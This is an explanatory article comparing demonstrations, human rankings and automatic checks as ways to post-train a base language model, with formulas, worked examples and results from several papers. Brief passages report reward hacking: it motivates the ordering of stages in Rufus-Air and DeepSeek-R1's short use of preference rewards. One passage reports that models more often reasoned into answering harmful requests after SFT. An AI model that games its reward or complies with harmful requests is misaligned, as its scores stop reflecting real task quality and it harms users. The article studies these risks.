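# Demonstrations, Human Rankings and Automatic Checks: What Limits Each Way of Training a Base Model

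## How demonstrations, rankings and automatic checks train a base model

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Developers then train it further, in a phase called post-training, to answer questions, follow instructions and complete tasks. Most of the feedback in this phase comes in one of three forms. People write good responses for the model to imitate, people compare the model's own responses and say which is better, or a program checks whether a response is correct. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, gives the rule of thumb that imitation teaches form, comparison teaches taste and checking teaches judgment. Researchers disagree about how much each kind of feedback can improve a model, and about where to spend additional money and expert time.

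### What a base model can and cannot do

A base model continues text, so it can produce the right fact without giving an answer a person would accept. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a dated note about an executive order and a fragment on plant breeders' rights. Lambert's *RLHF Book Full Text* compares this output with the answer from Tülu 3 405B, a fully post-trained model, which named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

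The gap comes from the training objective. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On the web, the text after an arithmetic question may be its solution, four multiple-choice options or the next question on the worksheet, so a base model spreads its probability over all of these.

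Careful prompting closes part of the gap between a base model and a post-trained one. Ouyang's team at OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models from the base model GPT-3, and their labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. When the team put a few worked examples at the start of GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%. Greater size did not make up for the lack of post-training, since labelers preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

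Lambert interprets such results as elicitation, meaning that pretraining determines most of what a model could do and post-training draws it out. He points to OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little except the post-training. The increase fits his view, but it also fits the view that post-training adds skills, since either could raise an average score.

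### One sum and one summary

The first example request is a word problem that asks how many pencils a teacher has left after buying 7 boxes of 12 and giving 3 pencils to each of 26 pupils. The answer is 6. The second asks for a three-sentence summary of a newspaper article about the closure of a town's bridge.

| What a person supplies | Pencil problem | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A worked solution: 84 bought, 78 given away, 6 left | Three good sentences |
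| Preference ranking | An ordering of several solutions the model wrote | An ordering of several summaries the model wrote |
| Automatic check | The number 6, and a rule for finding the final answer in a response | A sentence counter, but no program that can tell a good summary from a poor one |

A person must be able to do a task to write a demonstration of it, but only has to recognize better work to rank outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Someone ranking summaries of the bridge article still has to read the article and every candidate summary.

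A checker is a program that decides whether an output is right. Someone writes down the answer once, and the program can then grade any number of attempts. In mathematics, as Lambert describes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, the model usually places its final answer in a marked box, and the program extracts it with a simple pattern match and compares it with the key. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. Neither method can check whether a summary of the bridge article has kept what a resident most needs to know. Developers now try to fill that gap with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model judges one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that this approach depends strongly on that judge.

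### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to raise the probability of demonstrated responses. It keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and changes the text. Training pushes down this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the demonstrated response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ everything before that token. $D$ is the collection of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. A demonstrated token contributes 0.69 to the sum if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gives it probability 0.9.

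Training on demonstrations computes the loss only on the tokens the model should imitate. In *Rufus-Air*, a report on Amazon's post-training of an open base model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started with 44.5 billion tokens of conversation and computed the loss on 27.0 billion, leaving out system messages, user turns and tool output.

The formula has no term for correctness. The final "6" in the pencil solution weighs the same as any other token, and a different valid method counts as a departure from the demonstration. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss tracks quality only loosely. Their models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by the loss on held-out demonstrations, but human ratings kept improving with further passes, and the team trained for 16 passes.

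### Learning from rankings

Labelers for InstructGPT put between 4 and 9 responses to the same prompt in order. An ordering of 4 responses contains 6 pairs, and an ordering of 9 contains 36. To turn pairs into something a model can optimize, developers usually adopt the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula which supposes that every response has a hidden quality score $r^*$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

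The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes no prediction. A ranking therefore shows which summary of the bridge article is better, but not whether either is good. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, and shifted the scores so that their labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

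The hidden scores are unknown, so developers train a reward model, $r_\phi$, to estimate them. This is a language model, with weights $\phi$, whose output is a single number. Its loss is

$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is now the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response the person preferred and $y_l$ the one the person rejected. A reward model that scores the preferred summary one point higher incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair. If it has the two the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31.

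Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well under the reward model. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, receives a score for each, and shifts probability toward those that scored well. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

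The first term is the average reward on responses $y$ that the model itself writes to prompts $x$ from a prompt set $D$. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's current responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the starting model is 0.23 reward points.

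The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, trained on responses from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the new model within the range where the estimate is accurate; it also preserves some variety in the output. Without it, training can lead to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The objective also leaves out any skill that the reward model does not score. InstructGPT's performance fell on several public reading and translation benchmarks, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates.

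Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: the best possible model under the RLHF objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the total to one. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The rescaling term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference and leaves one line:

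$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{q_l}{q_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $q_w$ is the preferred response's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the starting model, and $q_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response. Training on this loss raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue. DPO saves a good deal of computation, but it still needs human rankings.

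### Learning from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts the checker in the reward model's place:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker accepts response } y \text{ to task } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the pass rate $p$ is the probability that the checker accepts a single rollout. When the reward is 0 or 1, the average reward on a task equals its pass rate, so RLVR directly optimizes pass rates. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. If rollouts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves the pencil problem a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of 90%. Much of the argument about what RLVR does to a model is over whether it raises pass@k for large $k$ or only the pass rate.

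The reward still has to become an update to the weights. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this by comparing rollouts on the same task with one another. The model makes $G$ attempts, the checker gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

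where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose the model tries the pencil problem 8 times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433$, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433$, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when calculating the standard deviation. Code that divides by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54.

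The rarer outcome in a group gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. If only one of 8 attempts succeeds, it gets +2.65. If seven succeed, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the advantages on tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

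The advantages then enter this objective, here in the form that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the incentive to change the model much based on one batch. The last term is the drift penalty from RLHF. DeepSeek-AI set its coefficient at only 0.001, and many implementations drop it, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

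GRPO does not require a checker. *DeepSeekMath* ran it with a reward model, and developers can also use rewards from a checker with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm used to train InstructGPT. The terms RLHF and RLVR describe where the reward comes from, while PPO and GRPO are procedures for turning that reward into model updates.

*DeepSeekMath* also shows that all these methods have the same basic form. Each one changes the log-probability of tokens, and a coefficient sets the direction and size of the change. In SFT the text comes from the demonstration set and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO the text comes from the model and the coefficient can be negative, so the model also learns what to avoid. For the pencil problem, SFT moves the model toward one person's solution, while GRPO moves it toward whichever of its own solutions ended in 6, including any that used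 faulty steps.

### The usual order of stages

Published recipes usually start with demonstrations, but the stages after that have changed since 2022. InstructGPT's training went from SFT to a reward model to RLHF. *Tulu 3* (2024), the open recipe behind the model that Lambert compared with Llama, used SFT, then preference tuning, and added RLVR as a new final stage.

Rufus-Air, from September 2026, moves training on human preferences to the end. Chang and colleagues ran SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding and on instruction following, then three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF. SFT comes first because a checker can only score answers in a format it can parse, and because later rewards work better at refining behavior than at building it from nothing. They ordered the remaining stages by how easily a model could game the reward. Mathematics and code run early because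 their checks are the hardest to fool. The preference judge runs last so that the model spends as little time as possible training on a score open to reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the task as intended. Instruction following is a partial exception. It runs early even though a language model judges it, because they thought that judge had little room to be gamed.

Their scores after each stage show the effect of each kind of reward. The reasoning stage raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 5.3 points and lowered the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 2.8. The final RLHF stage raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, below the 60.3% that the base model's original developer reached with its own post-training. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather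 than on full ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, so the order of the stages is better read as informed practice than as a tested result.

Other developers leave stages out. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by RLVR, with no RLHF because every training prompt had a programmatic check. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to a base model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model mixed languages, produced text that was hard to read and did poorly at general writing. For its successor, R1, the company added demonstrations before and between the reinforcement stages. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

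### Budget and cap

Any comparison of the three methods depends on whether the budget is measured in money paid for labels, number of labels, hours of expert time, or compute. There is no fixed rate for converting between these. Ten thousand rankings and ten thousand demonstrations, for example, may differ greatly in hours and price. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for rankings, with about 40 contractors to label them. Another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning needed no human labels. Rufus-Air used no newly commissioned human annotation. Its 9 million SFT examples, many of which had responses written by other models, came from public datasets. The expense was in compute, with 512 processors used for the SFT stage alone. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours by Lambert's account, about 5% of what pretraining its base model took.

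Critics of each method claim that it has a cap, a level of performance beyond which more feedback of the same kind no longer improves the model. A flat training curve alone does not establish a cap, because badly chosen prompts, poor settings or too little compute can also stall training. Better evidence would be a model that stalls on one source of feedback and then improves with a more skilled demonstrator, a more discerning rater or a more accurate checker.

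Training on demonstrations supposedly limits a model to the demonstrator's skill. DeepSeek-AI writes that models which replicate human reasoning are "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", but the paper presents this as a motive for the work, not a finding. R1-Zero's results show that a model can improve greatly at mathematics without demonstrations, but they don't show that demonstrations would have made it stop improving sooner.

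Rankings are thought to be limited by the rater's judgment, because a reward model can learn only the distinctions that raters can draw. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models in the same project predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. A cap at human judgment would produce similarly close figures, but this is weak evidence for one, since two careful readers can prefer different summaries of the bridge article without either being mistaken.

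The claim about automatic checks is that they are limited by whether a checker exists for the task and whether it is accurate. The pencil problem has an answer key, but the bridge article doesn't. Even with an answer key, a checker can make mistakes. For example, a program that looks for "6" may reject a response that ends in "six".

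## The case for demonstrations and the limit set by the demonstrator

Demonstrations suit tasks that people can do but cannot easily score. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that showing the desired behavior is often simple when designing a reward for it is hard. A local reporter can write a good summary of the bridge article without being able to say exactly what makes it good. Demonstrations also help with tasks that the base model never gets right, where reinforcement learning has no successful rollout to reinforce. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), reinforcement learning that does not start from strong demonstrations often stalls on harder problems where SFT does well. Some researchers add that a model needs very few demonstrations because it already has the knowledge and only has to learn how to present it.

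### A thousand good examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a strong base model into a good assistant.

They tested the idea with 1,000 demonstrations, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a creative writing forum on Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, while the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant. They then ran SFT on LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, without rankings or reinforcement learning.

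Crowd workers compared the result, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-generated examples. The competing responses all date from April 2023, so the percentages don't show how LIMA compares with current systems. Researchers still dispute the hypothesis.

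In further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade, which ChatGPT assigned on a six-point scale, by half a point. Varied prompts also led to higher grades than uniform ones, but increasing the number of examples as much as 16-fold made no difference. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent turns in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach conversation from nothing, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that the base model already had the ability. They also warned that writing such examples takes great mental effort and is hard to scale up.

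### Style improves before skill

LIMA's evidence consists mostly of preferences between chat responses, and a good style can win such comparisons. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy instead. They trained base models from the Llama and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, multi-step question answering or instruction following. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

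$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 4, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.19. Such a curve cannot continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but within the range they tested they found no point at which a thousand examples had been enough.

They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the pencil problem. GPT-4o then compared the two models' responses, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

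| Training set | Accuracy on GSM8K | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 GSM8K examples | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, but on multi-step questions it favored the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. An analysis of the wrong answers suggests why the results differed. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining up to the full training set.

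These results are evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is enough for any task. Like OLMoE's gains, they are less conclusive on the claim about pretraining, and Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only have learned to apply skills they already had.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the dispute measurable. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

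$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$P_\theta$ is a program with access to the weights. It may contain compressed training examples, a small set of weight changes or a prompt, so the definition puts all these ways of adapting a model on one scale. The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

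For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-trained versions of the same models reached that level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. Pretraining thus made the skill accessible, as Zhou and colleagues supposed, but bringing it out could still take a good deal of information. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so these sizes are upper limits.

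### Imitation copies the errors too

Demonstrations set the model's target. The SFT loss is lowest when the model exactly reproduces the demonstrators' distribution of responses. If 10% of the worked pencil solutions contain a subtraction error, a perfect imitator will make that error 10% of the time.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this limit. They assume that a pool of demonstrators answers the same range of prompts, with each demonstrator equally likely to answer any one of them. A model that matches the pool perfectly and samples from what it has learned earns the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's reward. This is the formal basis for the claim that imitation has a cap, even with unlimited data.

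A demonstrator who knows far more than the model can also teach it to make up facts. Suppose the demonstrated summary of the bridge article gives the year the bridge opened, which the article omits. A model that never learned the year can lower its loss only by memorizing it or by becoming more likely to supply plausible years. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) proposes restricting demonstrations to claims that the base model can support from its own knowledge. One way is to have the model write the responses itself, but the paper cautions that the model may then hallucinate or repeat false beliefs.

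### How errors compound over a long task

If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has a $0.99^{100}$ chance, or about 37%, of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. This applies however the model was trained, but imitation adds a further difficulty because one mistake can make the next more likely.

During SFT the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens. In use it continues from its own. If it writes that 7 boxes of 12 make 74 pencils, it must carry on from a line that may appear in no demonstration, and nothing in its training has shown it how to recover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured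 Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The imitator is $\pi$, the demonstrator is $\pi^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is the imitator's error rate in situations the demonstrator would encounter. The square arises because the imitator can first go wrong at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of around $\varepsilon$ at each, and one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

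The table compares two imitators with 99% accuracy. One recovers at once from every mistake, and the other never recovers, so each step after its first mistake is also wrong.

| Steps | Chance of no mistake | Average mistakes with instant recovery | Average mistakes with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the mistakes of the imitator that recovers and nearly quadruples those of the one that doesn't. At 100 steps the bound allows 100 mistakes, or one at every step, so it no longer limits anything. The quadratic growth therefore matters mainly while mistakes are still rare.

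Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the imitator gets into, and the imitator is trained again with those answers added to the training set. The gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's then grows in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could recover quickly from the imitator's mistakes. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models by having a teacher model grade text that the student has written.

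Foster and colleagues reply that ordinary imitation is better than this analysis suggests. The bound takes the error rate as given, whereas they ask how far the imitator falls short after learning from $n$ complete demonstrations with the log-probability loss that SFT uses. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they obtain

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

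where $R$ is the largest total reward available on the task, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models the learner chooses among, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The number of steps does not appear. If the only reward is 1 point for a correct final answer, $R$ is 1 whether the solution takes ten steps or a thousand. If every step can earn a point, the shortfall grows in proportion to length instead of its square.

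The 37% calculation is still correct if accuracy per step stays fixed at 99%, but their result implies that under the right conditions this accuracy would improve as demonstrations get longer. One condition is that the model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. Another is that some candidate model can reproduce the demonstrator exactly, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much more capable one. The result also assumes that the demonstrator is consistent, which is a strong assumption because people solve the same problem in different ways. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary and rewards come at every step, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although it need not occur in tasks that allow recovery.

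In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator fall further short of the demonstrator. Results on text generation were similar but less clear-cut. Even with no shortfall, the model would only match the demonstrator.

### Copying style without ability

In early 2023 many developers tried to match proprietary systems by training open models on ChatGPT's responses, and several reported near parity. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from public sources. About 70 crowd workers compared the trained models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

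But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the copies did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, and more ChatGPT data did not help. One copy answered a technical question about reinforcement learning in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, and that crowd workers without expertise or much time had missed the errors.

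Narrow imitation worked far better. After training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote, modeled on one factual benchmark, the copy approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark. Results also improved steadily with larger base models. Both findings are consistent with LIMA's conclusion that pretraining is important. However, the crowd workers' mistakes cast doubt on the kind of evidence LIMA relied on.

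The study doesn't show what a carefully checked set of demonstrations could do. Its broad dataset came from whatever users had chosen to post, and the filters removed duplicates and non-English text but not wrong answers.

### When a copy can beat its source

The proof that imitation cannot beat the best demonstrator assumes that the model samples from the full distribution it has learned. But developers often lower the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors its most probable outputs. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ usually means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the right answer a probability of 2/3 and a wrong one 1/3. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds of the right answer from 2:1 to 1,024:1.

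Low temperature thus turns the model into something like a majority vote of its demonstrators. Take three people who each answer 70% of problems correctly and whose errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The vote is right 78.4% of the time, which is more often than any of the three people is. With five such people, it would be right 83.7% of the time.

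Zhang and colleagues showed the effect in chess. They trained small models (50 million parameters) to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The models were not given the board or the rules, and they lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, but not when it was 1. The benefit came largely from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders.

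A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in its training moves and suggest that this is why. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player also lacks some of what a 2000 player understands. That understanding is missing from the data, so voting among the players' moves cannot recover it.

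Shared errors limit the three problem solvers in the same way. If all three make the same errors on the same problems, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each person alone. In a milder case, everyone gets the same one problem in five wrong, and each person independently solves 87.5% of the rest, which is still 70% overall. Three voters then reach 76.6%, and even a thousand could not exceed 80%. Voting also helps less on a task like the bridge summary, where no two demonstrators write the same three sentences and there may be no majority.

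The cap therefore depends on the errors the demonstrators share, and a varied group can have a higher cap than its best member. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result comes only from removing errors and is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes how a model can also surpass its sources by choosing the right specialist's skill for each question or by generalizing across skills. The demonstrators in that study were simulated experts with assigned areas of knowledge, so it remains uncertain how far human demonstrations allow either.

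### Whether imitation generalizes

Critics also argue that SFT teaches a model to repeat its examples, while reinforcement learning teaches it something it can use elsewhere. Chu and colleagues (2025) made this case in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using an arithmetic card game and a visual navigation task. When they changed the rules or the images, models trained with reinforcement learning adapted, while SFT models kept applying the rules they had trained on. Chu and colleagues still needed SFT to stabilize the output format before reinforcement learning would work.

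Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, attribute part of this failure to the training conditions. After one pass through about 20,000 mathematics demonstrations, their models improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere and got worse on some tests, much as earlier studies had found. When the team continued to eight passes, scores on coding, science and instruction following often fell at first and then rose above the base model's, so researchers who stopped training during the dip would have concluded that SFT does not generalize.

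The content of the demonstrations mattered at least as much. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model, on several sets of similar size and tested it on the 2024 AIME, LiveCodeBench programming problems and GPQA-Diamond science questions.

| Demonstrations | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, checked answers, full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
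| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, lower-quality solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| A number game, full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Training on poor solutions made the model worse at programming. Training on long worked reasoning about a simple number game helped with all three subjects, which suggests that the model learned habits such as checking results and backtracking. Demonstrations containing such corrections might also reduce compounding error, since they show the model how to recover from mistakes. Smaller models trained on the same material gained little and mainly wrote longer responses. After training, the models also more often reasoned their way into answering harmful requests.

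*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. The team's reinforcement learning run used eight rollouts per mathematics problem, while a typical SFT set has one demonstration per problem. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but scored lower on the other tests. With as many correct solutions as the reinforcement learning run had produced, about 39,000, SFT nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect rollouts closed it fully, possibly because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain useful steps.

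SFT overtook reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions it trained on came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% came from another, larger model. This shows that SFT can pass on general skills, but not that it could have produced them, because the model that wrote most of the demonstrations had been trained with rewards from automatic checks.

Some of the scores in this comparison may also reflect how the models formatted their answers. After SFT on the larger model's solutions alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would score about 10%. A score that far below chance suggests the grading program often could not find an answer in the model's output.

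The dispute remains unsettled. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, still finds an advantage for reinforcement learning, but traces it to the data and tries to close the gap by filtering the demonstrations. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that poor generalization may reflect unfavorable training conditions rather than an inherent inability. The evidence so far better supports the survey's view. The results of Chu and colleagues hold for the short demonstrations they used, but do not show that imitation always generalizes poorly.

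### Distillation and the teacher's limit

Ren's and Hou's teams used demonstrations generated by other models, which is now common. Training a model on the outputs or token probabilities of a stronger one is called distillation. It removes much of the labor that Zhou and colleagues described, but the trained model is then limited by the teacher model's ability instead of a human demonstrator's.

A checker can raise that limit somewhat. Ren and colleagues generated several responses to each problem and kept only those with correct answers. Hou and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts per problem to get one correct solution. A teacher that solves a problem only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 independent attempts, so the filtered demonstrations can be far more reliable than the teacher. But they include no solutions to problems the teacher never solves. In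 Hou's experiment, the larger teacher, Qwen3-14B, supplied solutions to 15,607 problems, and the smaller model trained with reinforcement learning supplied 14,512.

The smaller teacher had fewer solutions, but with one solution per problem, its demonstrations led to better results outside mathematics. Hou and colleagues think this is because it had started from the same base model as the student, so its solutions were closer to what the student would have written. A student may therefore stop improving well below a strong teacher's level, as the ChatGPT copies did, because it cannot learn from what the teacher demonstrates.

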